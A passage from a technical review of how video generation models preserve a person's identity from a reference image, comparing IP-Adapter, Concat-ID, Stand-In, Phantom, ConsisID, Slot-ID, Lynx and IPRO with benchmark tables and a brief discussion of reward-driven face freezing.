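When λ is 0, the adapter has no effect. At 0.5 the coat is clearly present but the forest is still stronger, and at 1 the coat is stronger. The text contributes the same amount each time, but its share of the total shrinks as λ rises.

As λ rises, the colours, clothing and style of the reference image appear in the scene the user described. At high values, the reference image starts to override the prompt, and a request for a new pose or a watercolour style may have little effect. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) also warn in *InstantID* that strengthening the image tokens to improve likeness can weaken text control. Changing λ cannot restore details that are missing from the four image tokens.

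### Three routes into video

The simplest way to use IP-Adapter for video is to generate a still of the subject in a new setting and give it to an image-to-video model as the first frame. The adapter isn't used during the animation, so the subject's appearance can drift as in any other clip. Any mistake in the still also becomes part of the image the video model is supposed to preserve.

Chen, Siarohin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-subject Open-set Personalization in Video Generation*, call poor subject consistency in long videos a notable limitation of first-frame animation. Their tests also suggest that the still often doesn't look much like the person. They generated stills from 1,285 face crops taken from real videos, using a face-specific version of IP-Adapter, and the average face similarity was 0.269. Their own video model, Video Alchemist, scored 0.382. These averages count a missing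 face as 0, so they are lower than most published scores. When five people compared the outputs of four methods for 200 of the cases, they chose Video Alchemist as the most faithful 68.4 per cent of the time and IP-Adapter 20.2 per cent.

A second route is to put the adapter inside a video generator built from an image model. AnimateDiff, for example, is Stable Diffusion with added motion layers. The original layers process each frame as a separate image, and the motion layers pass information between frames. IP-Adapter fits into the original layers unchanged, and every frame receives the same image tokens.

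The third route is to build a similar attention into the video model. In Wan2.1, the CLIP features of the user's picture enter through a separate cross-attention, for which *Wan* cites IP-Adapter. The first stage of training omitted this branch so that the model would stay sensitive to the prompt. Fine-tuning added it because the given frames alone supplied too little context, particularly when there were very few of them.

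### The same tokens in every frame

In a video, the formula for frame t becomes

Z_t = Attention(Q_t, K_text, V_text) + λ·Attention(Q_t, K_image, V_image)

IP-Adapter anchors the subject's appearance because only the query Q_t changes from frame to frame. The last frame has the same access to the reference as the first, and errors in the frames between cannot corrupt the image tokens.

For the same reason, the tokens contain no information about earlier frames. Suppose the reference picture shows a woman in a hat facing the camera. In the video she turns away, and the model invents a plait down her back. If she turns away again later, nothing in the image tokens encodes the plait. If she takes off the hat, the tokens still encode a woman wearing one. Such details can persist only through the layers that connect frames, and only while the relevant frames are within reach of those layers.

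A constant signal can also hold the subject still, because the tokens describe the subject's pose and expression as well as their identity. IP-Adapter's training probably makes this worse, since it rewarded the adapter for reproducing everything in the reference. Two experiments with other models support this explanation. In *ID-Animator*, He, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an adapter for AnimateDiff using reference faces from randomly chosen frames of each training video. When they always used the face from the first frame, dynamic degree, the measure of motion, fell from 0.507 to 0.182, while face similarity hardly changed (0.315 and 0.321).

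In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues blurred, flipped, rotated and recoloured the reference pictures during training. This raised dynamic degree from 0.506 to 0.570 and lowered subject similarity only from 0.609 to 0.600. When prompted for a smiling woman, the model trained without these changes copied the expression from her reference picture.

Adding IP-Adapter to a video model can also lower the quality of the footage. *StableAnimator* (Tu, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reports this for image-to-video models that animate a person to follow a given sequence of body poses. On 100 videos from the internet, adding IP-Adapter to one model raised face similarity from 0.324 to 0.511, but it also raised FVD, a measure of how far generated videos differ statistically from real ones, from 371 to 485. With another model, MagicAnimate, face similarity rose from 0.338 to 0.541, and FVD more than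 doubled, from 399 to 836.

Tu and colleagues think the motion layers are responsible. An adapter designed for still images relies on the image features having a stable distribution, and the motion layers shift it. They therefore rescaled the output F of the face attention to match the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the output I of a parallel image attention, before adding the two:

F′ = σ_I · (F − μ_F) / σ_F + μ_I

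With plain addition, their system had a face similarity of 0.716 and an FVD of 413. With rescaling, the figures were 0.805 and 350, so both likeness and video quality improved. The system also adjusts each video towards a higher ArcFace score while generating it. With rescaling but without that adjustment, face similarity was 0.782.

### Why CLIP loses the face

CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, so its embeddings mainly preserve what captions describe. A caption such as "a smiling man in a grey suit" fits thousands of men, and the training does little to make CLIP distinguish between them. According to Wang and colleagues, CLIP's features mostly capture broad properties such as composition, style and colours.

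Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training one version of Video Alchemist with CLIP as the image encoder and another with DINOv2. The CLIP version followed prompts better (0.269 against 0.257) but preserved subjects less well (0.569 against 0.600). The difference in subject preservation may be slightly inflated, because subject similarity was measured with a DINO network.

One remedy for faces is to use a face recogniser's embedding as the input, as IP-Adapter FaceID does. It keeps the second cross-attention and adds LoRA layers, which are small trained corrections to the model's existing attention weights. A variant called FaceIDPlus uses the recognition embedding to select details from the CLIP features.

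Face-recognition embeddings have drawbacks as inputs because they are compact. An ArcFace embedding has 512 numbers and contains little information about hair or clothing. In experiments for *Omni-ID* (2024), an IP-Adapter took 75,000 training steps to converge with ArcFace embeddings and about 5,000 with CLIP features.

InstantID adds a second network, IdentityNet, to guide the shape of the face. IdentityNet receives the recognition embedding and five points marking the eyes, nose and mouth. Wang and colleagues used only five points to avoid fixing the face shape or the position of the lips. *StoryMaker* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested still images with 40 characters and 20 prompts, and reported a face similarity of 0.739 for InstantID and 0.667 for IP-Adapter FaceID. But even five points restrict the result. *Arc2Face* (2024) found that InstantID's faces varied little in pose and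 expression, which is consistent with its high copy-paste score on MultiID-Bench.

ID-Animator uses face recognition only during training, when a recogniser scores how closely the generated face matches the reference and the score serves as a reward. The adapter's input is still CLIP features, from which a small trained network extracts the parts relevant to the face. Training took about 13,000 videos and less than a day on one graphics processor.

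### IP-Adapter as a video baseline

Two groups have tested versions of IP-Adapter inside AnimateDiff. He et al. generated 2,500 videos per method, from 50 people and 50 prompts. Wu, Zhang et al. (2024) used 16 people and 25 prompts in *VideoMaker*.

| Test | Method | Face similarity | CLIP-I | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | AnimateDiff, no reference | – | – | 0.380 |
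| | IP-Adapter Plus Face | 0.266 | 0.805 | 0.197 |
| | IP-Adapter FaceID Portrait | 0.411 | 0.587 | 0.217 |
| | ID-Animator | 0.316 | 0.850 | 0.539 |
| Wu and colleagues | IP-Adapter | 0.199 | 0.777 | 0.103 |
| | IP-Adapter Plus | 0.220 | 0.778 | 0.100 |
| | IP-Adapter FaceID | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.120 |
| | ID-Animator | 0.322 | 0.472 | 0.283 |
| | VideoMaker | 0.805 | 0.829 | 0.373 |

In the VideoMaker test, the original IP-Adapter had a high CLIP-I score but a face similarity of only 0.199, far below the average of 0.521 between two real photographs of the same person on MultiID-Bench. The similarity between neighbouring frames was 0.998, so the videos were very steady but didn't preserve the person's identity. IP-Adapter Plus, which uses more detailed CLIP features, was hardly better, so the main problem seems to be what CLIP encodes.

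Switching to a face-recognition embedding raised face similarity to 0.561 but lowered CLIP-I to 0.585 and DINO-I from 0.683 to 0.441. We would expect this if FaceID preserves the face but loses much of the hair, clothing and general look.

In the test by He and colleagues, all the IP-Adapter versions produced videos with very little motion. Their dynamic degree was little more than half that of AnimateDiff without a reference. Wu and colleagues also attribute the adapters' high frame-to-frame consistency to the videos being nearly static.

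ID-Animator's CLIP-I is the highest in one test and the lowest in the other, perhaps because He and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on faces. Its face similarity varies much less between tests. In a third test, *Customizing Video Portraits via Identity-ActionDecoupling* (2026) reports a face similarity of 0.34 for ID-Animator, 0.54 for ConsisID and 0.71 for its own method. VideoMaker, which scored 0.805, takes a different approach and feeds the reference into the model's self-attention as an extra frame. Its low naturalness score on OpenS2V-Eval suggests that some of this likeness comes from copying the reference.

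All these figures are averages over short clips, so they reveal little about drift.

### Lynx

Adapters are still in use. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey from October, lists them among the main ways to preserve identity in video. In *Lynx*, a CVPR 2026 paper, Sang, Zhi and colleagues at ByteDance added two adapters to a frozen Wan2.1 model with 14 billion parameters.

The ID-adapter follows the FaceID pattern. It converts an ArcFace embedding into 16 tokens, which the video model attends to through extra cross-attention. When the developers trained the network that does this conversion from scratch, the generated faces did not resemble the reference. When they started from InstantID's weights, the faces were recognisable after 10,000 steps.

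The Ref-adapter supplies the detail a recognition embedding lacks. It compresses the reference picture with Wan's autoencoder and, without adding noise, runs the result through a frozen copy of the video model with the prompt "image of a face". At every layer, the model generating the video attends to the features the frozen copy computed at the same layer.

The model was trained first on still images and then on video to restore motion, because training on images alone produced largely static videos. In 21 million of the 50.2 million training pairs, the developers altered the expression or lighting of the reference to discourage copying.

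They tested Lynx on 40 people with 20 prompts each, making 800 videos. The people were ten celebrities, ten AI-generated portraits and 20 subjects of licensed photographs. Three face recognisers measured likeness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the rest:

| Model | Face similarity (insightface) | Face similarity (facexlib) | Prompt following | Natural motion | Video quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx | 0.699 | 0.779 | 0.722 | 0.837 | 0.956 |
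| SkyReels-A2 | 0.678 | 0.715 | 0.471 | 0.824 | 0.870 |
| Phantom | 0.659 | 0.664 | 0.690 | 0.828 | 0.888 |
| Stand-In | 0.576 | 0.611 | 0.582 | 0.823 | 0.926 |
| VACE | 0.548 | 0.594 | 0.691 | 0.851 | 0.935 |
| MAGREF | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.612 | 0.812 | 0.886 |

The two recognisers in the table are both versions of ArcFace, the network that supplies Lynx's input, so they may favour Lynx. The third, ByteDance's own, ranked the six models in the same order and gave Lynx 0.781. Lynx also has the best score for prompt following, so it is probably not just copying the reference. SkyReels-A2 comes close to Lynx on likeness but scores far lower on prompt following, which Sang and colleagues attribute to copying.

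With only the ID-adapter, the model scored 0.655 for face similarity and 0.624 for prompt following. With only the Ref-adapter, it scored 0.523 and 0.738. Most of the facial likeness therefore comes from the ID-adapter's recognition embedding. The Ref-adapter's picture features add to the likeness and also help the model follow the prompt.

Both adapters work from a single fixed photograph, so neither can record what earlier frames showed. Adding identity information may also worsen some errors in the wider scene. Sang and colleagues show failures such as a train that moves backwards before it moves forwards and a violinist whose bow never touches the strings. They attribute such errors partly to Wan2.1 and partly to the identity input.

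## How do newer video models use a reference image?

Lynx processes its reference image through separate attention layers, as IP-Adapter does. Many other recent video models use a simpler method, which converts the reference into the same kind of tokens as the video and adds them to the same sequence. The layers that keep one frame consistent with the next can then use the reference too.

### Concat-ID

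Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Concat-ID*, did this with CogVideoX-5B, an open text-to-video model, without adding any new modules to it. They cut the background out of the user's photograph and pad the photograph to the size of a video frame. The video model's own autoencoder then compresses it like a single frame. The result goes at the end of the noisy video latent Z, so with M reference pictures the network receives

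Z′ = [Z, c₁, c₂, …, c_M]

where each c is one compressed picture. The network processes the whole sequence with self-attention, so a token in the tenth frame can draw on the reference in the same way as it draws on the ninth frame.

Attention alone doesn't account for order, so the model labels every token with a time, a row and a column. Zhong and colleagues give each reference image its own time, offset from the video's times, which distinguishes it from the frames and from the other reference images.

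This method passes far more of the picture to the model. IP-Adapter derives its four tokens from a single CLIP embedding, while Wan's autoencoder would turn a 512 × 512 photograph into 1,024 tokens of 64 numbers each, or about 65,000 numbers. Each token corresponds to one patch of the photograph. Unlike CLIP, the autoencoder was also trained to reconstruct images. Because the reference has the same format as the video, the model needs no extra network to translate it.

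*Phantom* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which uses both kinds of input, provides the clearest evidence for this. Removing the CLIP features hardly changed DINO-I, which went from 0.523 to 0.519. Removing the autoencoder's latents lowered it to 0.302, and even CLIP-I fell from 0.714 to 0.512. Faces made from CLIP features alone were smooth but less like the person, and CLIP also reproduced lettering and patterns on objects poorly.

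Adding a reference image takes more computation because it lengthens the token sequence. A five-second Wan clip has 21 time slices of 1,560 tokens each, and a reference padded to full frame size adds one more slice, or 4.8 per cent more tokens. Every token attends to every other, so the attention computation grows with the square of the sequence length. It increases by about 10 per cent for one reference and 42 per cent for four.

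### Why this invites copying

A model that receives every detail of a reference photograph can reproduce the whole photograph, including the expression and lighting. In the simplest training set-up, the reference is a face cropped from the same video that the model has to reconstruct, so the model learns to copy these details because doing so lowers the loss.

Zhong and colleagues tried to correct this by training in three stages. The first used 1.3 million videos, with references taken from the same video. The second used 800,000 pairs with references from a different video, where the two faces had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9. The third used 50,000 videos, also with references from other videos, but with a higher similarity of 0.9 to 0.99.

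| After stage | Face similarity (ArcFace) | Prompt following | CLIP distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.237 | 0.274 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.248 | 0.434 |
| 3 | 0.442 | 0.242 | 0.325 |

Zhong and colleagues use the last column to measure how freely the face can change, and count a larger distance as better. But a different person's face would also score well, because it too is far from the reference. After the second stage, the model had the best score on this measure, but its face similarity had fallen to 0.185, a third of what it had been. The second stage had removed most of the likeness along with the copying. The pairs were matched only by similarity, so some may have shown two different people who looked alike, which could explain the loss. The third stage recovered much of the likeness, but perhaps also some of the copying.

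Concat-ID tested its finished model on 873 combinations of a prompt and one of 97 face pictures. The model scored 0.442 for face similarity and 0.242 for prompt following, compared with 0.432 and 0.237 for ConsisID and 0.289 and 0.204 for ID-Animator. Concat-ID and ConsisID share a base model, which makes comparing them unusually fair, and their scores differ only slightly. The tests had no automatic score for naturalness, but three people compared 100 pairs of videos and clearly preferred Concat-ID to ConsisID for likeness, for matching the described expressions and poses, and for natural motion.

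### Stand-In

Zhong and colleagues retrained all of CogVideoX's weights. Stand-In also adds the compressed reference image to the sequence, but it keeps the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 model fixed and trains only LoRA layers that adjust the queries, keys and values of the reference tokens. These layers have 153 million parameters, about 1 per cent of the model, and 2,000 videos were enough to train them.

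In Concat-ID, the reference tokens also attend to the video, so unfinished frames can alter the model's internal picture of the person. Stand-In blocks this direction. With V for the video and I for the reference image,

output for the video = Attention(Q_V, [K_V, K_I], [V_V, V_I])

output for the reference = Attention(Q_I, K_I, V_I)

The video tokens can attend to the reference image's tokens, which attend only to each other. The reference's keys and values therefore stay the same at every denoising step, so the system can compute them once and reuse them. With this caching, Stand-In adds 2.3 per cent to the running time.

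The two methods also label positions differently. Concat-ID gives the reference image the same rows and columns as a video frame, so an eye near the top left of the photograph has the same row and column as that spot in every frame. Stand-In gives the reference a time of −1 and rows and columns outside the frame, which makes the model less likely to put a feature in the same place in the scene as in the photograph.

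Both changes made a large difference to face similarity, which fell from 0.724 to 0.422 with ordinary self-attention and to 0.536 with shared rows and columns. Naturalness, which GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5, fell only from 3.922 to 3.855 and 3.755, respectively. But a model with so few trainable weights and training videos has little chance to learn how to use the reference on its own, so the restrictions may matter less when developers retrain the whole model on a million videos.

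### Phantom and VACE

Phantom's base model has one branch for video tokens and another for text tokens, and the two exchange information through attention. Liu and colleagues add each reference image's autoencoder encoding to the video branch and its CLIP features to the text branch. During training, they withheld the autoencoder encoding 70 per cent of the time, because the model otherwise tended to underuse the CLIP features. They also took reference images from videos other than the training target to discourage the model from copying them.

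At each denoising step, Phantom makes one prediction with neither input, one with the reference alone, and one with both the reference and the text. It combines them as

x = x_none + 3·(x_ref − x_none) + 7.5·(x_both − x_ref)

The 3 sets how strongly the reference image influences the result, and the 7.5 sets how strongly the text does. Text guidance alone normally needs two predictions per step, so adding a third increases computation by about half.

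In a test on 50 portraits, Phantom had a face similarity of 0.581 with ArcFace, compared with 0.542 for the commercial model Hailuo and 0.538 for ConsisID. It also had the highest prompt-following score, at 24.12, compared with 23.31 for Hailuo and 21.76 for ConsisID. A second test used 50 pictures of people, animals, products and other subjects, and 450 videos per model. Kling 1.6 scored higher than Phantom on DINO-I, which measures likeness to the reference (0.554 against 0.523), but followed prompts less well (21.62 against 23.41). Liu and colleagues observed that Kling's videos often opened with a near-copy of the reference, which would raise its DINO-I. Neither test included a naturalness score like Stand-In's.

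Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *VACE*, wanted one model for both generating and editing video. Their model takes a sequence of frames F and a matching sequence of masks M, where 0 means "keep this" and 1 means "generate this". For l reference pictures and a video of n frames, the input is

F = r₁, …, r_l, then n blank frames

M = l masks of 0, then n masks of 1

The system places the reference images before the video as extra frames to keep, then drops them from the finished clip. A side branch, made of copies of some of the main model's transformer blocks, processes the frames and their masks and adds its outputs to the main model. The main model's own weights stay fixed.

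Jiang and colleagues compared a small version of VACE with Kling 1.6, Pika 2.2 and Vidu 2.0 on reference-to-video generation, using about 20 cases for each type of task. They reported VBench's subject consistency, which compares frames with one another, but did not report how closely the subject resembled the reference. VACE had the highest consistency, 98.54 per cent against Kling's 93.79, but only 30 per cent of its videos counted as dynamic, compared with 85 per cent of Kling's. Human raters scored Kling higher than VACE for both prompt following (4.22 against 3.47 out of 5) and video quality (3.80 against 3.30). The researchers acknowledge that VACE cannot fully maintain identity from a reference, which they attribute to limited training data and computing power.

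### ConsisID

ConsisID is older than these models and combines both approaches. In *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation by Frequency Decomposition*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that a video transformer learns more easily when its input contains coarse, low-frequency information, such as the outline and proportions of a face. They argue that it is worse at picking up fine, high-frequency information, such as the texture of the eyes and lips, which must therefore be supplied separately.

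ConsisID handles coarse (low-frequency) and fine (high-frequency) facial features separately. It captures the coarse features by combining the face picture with a drawing of its key points, compressing both, and stacking them onto the noisy latent as extra channels. It captures the fine features by merging the outputs of a face recogniser and CLIP, then feeding the result into the transformer's blocks through cross-attention. The frequency labels are loose because the face picture used for the coarse features also contains fine detail. The key points are meant to emphasise the face's overall shape.

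In a reduced test, face similarity was 0.73 with both routes, 0.66 without the recogniser and CLIP features, and 0.05 without the autoencoder's compressed picture. Most of the likeness therefore comes from the autoencoder, much as in Phantom. But when the model used only the compressed picture, the face tended to copy the photograph, and the prompt-following score fell from 36.77 to 34.48.

The main test used 30 people, five photographs of each, and 90 prompts. ConsisID scored 0.58 for face similarity and 27.93 for prompt-following, compared with 0.32 and 24.97 for ID-Animator. ID-Animator did better on FID (117 against 152), which measures how far generated faces differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Yuan and colleagues give this little weight because FID often doesn't match human judgement, and in 103 questionnaires people preferred ConsisID for visual quality as well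 as likeness.

Yuan and colleagues also compared ConsisID with the first-frame route, using an image generator, PhotoMaker, to make a still of the person and four image-to-video models to animate it. ConsisID scored 0.46 for face similarity, and the best of the four models, a version of CogVideoX, scored 0.37. The animated stills mostly followed the prompt slightly better than ConsisID's videos did. A low average face similarity could come from a poor likeness in the still or from later drift, although the researchers did see the likeness decay over time in the animated stills.

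### Slot-ID

A single photograph shows a face from only one angle, so Slot-ID uses a one- to two-second clip of the person and a nearly frontal still from that clip. It condenses the clip into six tokens and the still into two, and puts these before the prompt's tokens. A frozen Wan model processes them all through cross-attention, whereas the other recent designs put the reference in the video's own sequence.

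To make the six tokens, the system compresses the clip with Wan's autoencoder and adds the difference between each time slice and the one before, which represents movement. Six trained queries, called slots, then collect information from the result. With ordinary attention, several slots could attend to the same sharp frontal view. Sinkhorn normalisation counteracts this by rescaling the attention weights until every slot has about the same total weight and every part of the clip contributes about equally. The system makes three of these passes over the clip, updating the queries between passes.

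*Slot-ID* reports a face similarity of 0.729 with the full method, 0.517 with ordinary attention weights and 0.405 with only one round of reading. Using the still alone gave 0.642, and repeating it to make a motionless clip raised the score only to 0.658, so most of the benefit comes from the real footage rather than the additional tokens.

This also affects how to read Slot-ID's comparison with other methods. The test used new YouTube videos of people who were not in the training data, with prompts that called for large movements or changes of view. Slot-ID received a clip, while the other methods received one frontal frame from it. Slot-ID's lead therefore shows that a clip helps, but not that Slot-ID uses a photograph better than the other methods do. Given only the still frame, it would have ranked below Phantom-14B, Stand-In and EchoVideo, another face-based method.

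### Scores from the same test

ConsisID's face similarity was 0.58 in its developers' main test, 0.46 in their comparison with image-to-video models, 0.43 in the tests of Concat-ID and Stand-In, and 0.42 in that of Slot-ID. Scores from different tests are clearly not interchangeable. Two of these tests cover several of the methods at once. Both measure naturalness by the rules of OpenS2V-Eval and prompt following with the same type of video-text network, but on different scales:

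| Test | Method | Face similarity | Naturalness | Prompt following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-In's | Stand-In | 0.724 | 3.922 | 20.59 |
| | VACE-14B | 0.647 | 3.728 | 19.52 |
| | Phantom-14B | 0.519 | 3.828 | 20.48 |
| | Concat-ID on Wan | 0.501 | 3.650 | 19.67 |
| | Concat-ID on CogVideoX | 0.439 | 3.372 | 19.36 |
| | ConsisID | 0.432 | 3.233 | 20.55 |
| Slot-ID's | Slot-ID | 0.729 | 3.917 | 0.634 |
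| | Phantom-14B | 0.699 | 3.912 | 0.615 |
| | Stand-In | 0.697 | 3.887 | 0.611 |
| | ConsisID | 0.418 | 3.107 | 0.640 |

The ranking of Stand-In and Phantom depends on who ran the test. Stand-In scores far higher in its own paper, the two are level in the Slot-ID paper, and Phantom leads in the Lynx paper, with 0.659 to Stand-In's 0.576. Human ratings of likeness also vary. Raters gave Stand-In 4.10 out of 5 and Phantom 2.37 in the Stand-In paper, but 3.20 and 3.46 in the Slot-ID paper. The choice of prompts and faces evidently affects the results, and each paper's own method came first in its tests.

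The base model matters too. Moving Concat-ID from CogVideoX to Wan raised both its face similarity and its naturalness. In Stand-In's test, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of VACE scored 0.223 for face similarity, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.647. Some of the difference between ConsisID and the newer methods therefore probably comes from better video models rather than a better way of supplying the reference.

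### Choosing between the designs

| Method | Detail from the reference | Added cost | Subjects | With a given first frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concat-ID | Full compressed picture | Full retraining; about 5% more tokens per reference on Wan | Up to three people | Yes, in an adapted version |
| Stand-In | Full compressed picture | 1% more parameters; 2.3% more time | One | Leaves the first frame free |
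| Phantom | Compressed picture and CLIP features | Full retraining; a third prediction per step | One to four | Tested only as reference-to-video |
| VACE | Compressed picture, through a side branch | Copies of 8 of Wan's 40 blocks | Several | Yes |
| ConsisID | Compressed picture, recogniser and CLIP features | 0.5 billion parameters; about 2% more time | One | The face occupies that input |
| Slot-ID | Eight tokens from a clip and a still | 5.1% more time; 2 GB more memory | One | Leaves the first frame free |

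Slot-ID passes along the least detail from any single view but has the highest face similarity in its own test. This is possible because face similarity takes little account of fine detail. To preserve a logo or the pattern on a dress, using the full compressed picture is safer.

With several subjects, the model also has to match each reference image to the right subject. Concat-ID uses the order of the images to set each person's position. In a test on 14 pairs of people, its face similarity was 0.492, compared with 0.293 for Ingredients, an earlier method on the same base model, but it followed prompts slightly less well. Phantom relies on the wording of the prompt. If a user asks for a family of three at dinner, a language model rewrites the prompt to describe each person's clothes and appearance. These rewrites, together with similarly detailed captions in training, raised the success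 rate from 65 to 95 per cent.

For image-to-video, a model has to take both the reference and the user's opening picture. ConsisID puts the reference face in the input that an image-to-video model uses for its first frame, so it can't take both. The face also doesn't line up with the scene, and Zhong and colleagues found visible faults in the first frame of ConsisID's videos as a result. VACE can take both because it treats the opening picture as one more frame to keep after the references. Stand-In and Slot-ID leave the first-frame input free, but their developers tested them on text-to-video models. Xue and colleagues combined Stand-In with VACE to make a person follow a sequence of poses, and the face became more like the reference.

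A separate reference image is most useful when the opening picture leaves out something that appears later in the video. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a clip starts with a person seen from behind, and the image-to-video model invents a face when the person turns round. A portrait supplied with the opening picture could give the model the person's real face.

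## Can a model be trained to keep the identity in its first frame?

The methods described so far give the video model extra information. IPRO (Identity-Preserving Reward-guided Optimization) instead adjusts the weights of an image-to-video model, using a face recogniser's score as the training signal, and leaves the model's inputs and architecture unchanged. Shen and colleagues released it in October 2025, and it appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026.

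IPRO is based on the view that the first frame already contains the identity, so extra pictures of the face are redundant and drift is a failure to preserve that identity. To counter exposure bias, IPRO trains the model on its own output, using a face recogniser to score how well the face is preserved.

Among methods that inject a face, Concat-ID takes up to three people and Phantom up to four, so Shen and colleagues overstate the limitation when they also object that such methods are built for one person.

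### What the first frame leaves out

The premise is most convincing for a large face looking at the camera. IPRO instead focuses on small faces in both training and testing. Its training set includes only clips in which the largest face in each frame measures at most 100 × 100 pixels. Compression may already have removed some of the detail that identifies such a face, and training the generator better can't restore it.

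Hidden faces are a problem for the training as well as the premise. Shen and colleagues list sudden identity changes at occlusions as a symptom of drift, but they removed clips in which phones, masks or other objects covered the face, so the model had little chance to learn to recover a face after an occlusion. *Aura* notes that ArcFace, the recogniser, is unreliable on profiles and partly covered faces, so it also provides a poor training signal in these cases.

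A single photograph leaves part of the head unseen. *AnyID* calls generation from a single reference an ill-posed problem, and Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Image Is Enough* that one image fixes a person's identity at only one pose. Their system animates a photograph to follow a sequence of body poses. It first uses an image generator to show the person in a few of those poses, mostly ones far from the photograph's. It then trains a small LoRA for that person on the generated images that ArcFace rates as the closest match.

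The results support Shen and colleagues more than they support the objection. The drawings come from the same single photograph plus the generator's general knowledge of people, so they contain no new facts about this person. But face similarity rose from 0.690 to 0.731 in a small test, and the adapted model matched or beat one trained on five real frames. A photograph can contain more information about a face than the model normally uses, even if it doesn't determine how the person looks in profile.

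The same logic applies to IPRO. At run time, the trained model receives only the first frame and prompt. If its faces resemble that frame more closely than the base model's do, with as much motion, the base model must have been losing likeness it could have kept. Such a gain couldn't show that the frame contains everything needed to preserve the person's identity.

### Training on a recogniser's score

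One round of training works like this:

1. The system takes the first frame of a real video and generates a new video from it, starting from pure noise. A faster version of Wan2.2 does this in 8 denoising steps.
2. A frozen decoder turns the result into ordinary frames.
3. ArcFace computes an embedding for each generated face and compares it with the faces in all frames of the real video.
4. The system works out how a small change in each weight would alter the score. It sends this information, the gradient, back through the last four denoising steps.
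5. It adjusts the weights to raise the score, with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

For F real frames x_j and F′ generated frames x̂_i, with φ for ArcFace, the reward is

s_i = (1/F) Σ_j cos(φ(x̂_i), φ(x_j))

R = (1/F′) Σ_i s_i

The penalty compares the direction v_θ that the model now predicts with the direction v_ref that the original model would have predicted from the same state:

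D = Σ_t ω_t · ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − v_ref(x_t, t)‖²

Here ω_t weights each step. The developers derive this from the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In effect, training minimises D − 0.1·R. Training takes only 100 updates with 64 videos each, and the trained model runs as fast as before.

Sending the gradient through every step would use a lot of memory. Shen and colleagues use only the last four steps because facial detail mostly forms late in denoising, and their tests support this. Face similarity was 0.659 with only the last step, 0.694 with four steps and 0.697 with five. The last step alone accounted for 70 per cent of the gain over the untrained model. When they applied the gradient to early, noisy steps instead, the score was 0.646.

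The comparison with all the real frames is meant to discourage copying. If the reward compared each generated face with the first frame alone, the model could raise it most easily by holding the opening expression. Comparing each face with the real frame from the same moment would help little in ordinary training, where the network starts from a noisy version of that frame.

The pool of faces moves the target away from the first frame, but the highest score still goes to a face that never changes. Suppose the pool holds three faces of one person from a real video, with embeddings at 0°, 30° and 60°, the first being the opening frame. A generated video that repeats the opening face throughout scores (1 + 0.87 + 0.5)/3 = 0.79. One that moves through all three faces, as the real person did, scores 0.83, but one that holds the middle face throughout scores 0.91. Natural variation therefore has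 to come from the original model, which is why the penalty matters so much.

### The gains

The main test used 600 scenes with small faces and measured ArcFace similarity to the input picture. Shen and colleagues applied IPRO to three models:

| Model | Face similarity before | After | Dynamic degree before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house model, 15 billion parameters | 0.477 | 0.696 | 8.93 | 8.31 |
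| Wan2.2 5B | 0.379 | 0.546 | 27.79 | 27.26 |
| Wan2.2 A14B | 0.578 | 0.694 | 19.45 | 19.17 |

All three improved a lot, though the trained 5B model still scored below the untrained A14B. All three motion scores fell slightly. These scores come from VBench's own test pictures, so they don't directly show how much the small faces moved.

Starting from Wan2.2 A14B, the researchers also tried several alternatives:

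| Method | Face similarity |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.578 |
| MoCA, adapted to image-to-video | 0.582 |
| Concat-ID, adapted to image-to-video | 0.606 |
| Reward from CLIP instead of ArcFace | 0.610 |
| Reward for smoothness between frames | 0.613 |
| DPO | 0.628 |
| GRPO | 0.633 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with a face loss | 0.639 |
| IPRO | 0.694 |

The most informative comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model on real videos with face similarity added to the loss and achieved slightly more than half of IPRO's gain. The main difference is that IPRO trains the model on its own output instead of real videos. Reducing exposure bias may therefore account for a little under half of IPRO's improvement, assuming both methods were tuned with equal care. The rest seems to come simply from training for face similarity.

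DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of videos, one preferred to the other. According to Shen and colleagues, the preferred video may have been chosen because it was sharper or prettier, so the training signal for identity is mixed with signals for other qualities.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) generates a group of videos for one prompt and scores each against the rest. A video with reward r_i gets the advantage

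A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training makes videos with positive advantages more likely. The trouble is that videos made from one picture and one prompt tend to look alike. Four with rewards of 0.59, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.61 would get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the same as if the rewards had been 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70. A difference that may be pure noise then drives the update. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, describe the same weakness in text-to-video training, where rewards within a group bunch together as training goes on.

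Shen and colleagues also ran a user study, in which 96 volunteers compared randomly ordered videos made with and without IPRO from 50 of the small-face pictures. The volunteers clearly preferred IPRO for identity, both on the in-house model and on Wan2.2. The two versions scored about equal on visual quality, match with the prompt and amount of motion.

### Frozen faces

Without the penalty, IPRO reached a much higher face similarity, 0.754, but the faces had mostly stopped moving. A recogniser's embedding shifts with pose and expression, so training can easily raise the score by keeping the face still. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the score in a way that defeats its purpose.

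Shen and colleagues counted the frozen faces by using Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify whether the face in each test video stayed "too rigidly consistent with the first frame".

| Version | Face similarity | Judged frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 A14B, untrained | 0.578 | 7% |
| No penalty | 0.754 | 58% |
| Penalty weight equal to the reward weight | 0.722 | 52% |
| Penalty weight 10 times the reward weight (IPRO) | 0.694 | 10% |
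| Penalty weight 100 times the reward weight | 0.637 | 9% |
| IPRO without the pool of faces | 0.739 | 52% |

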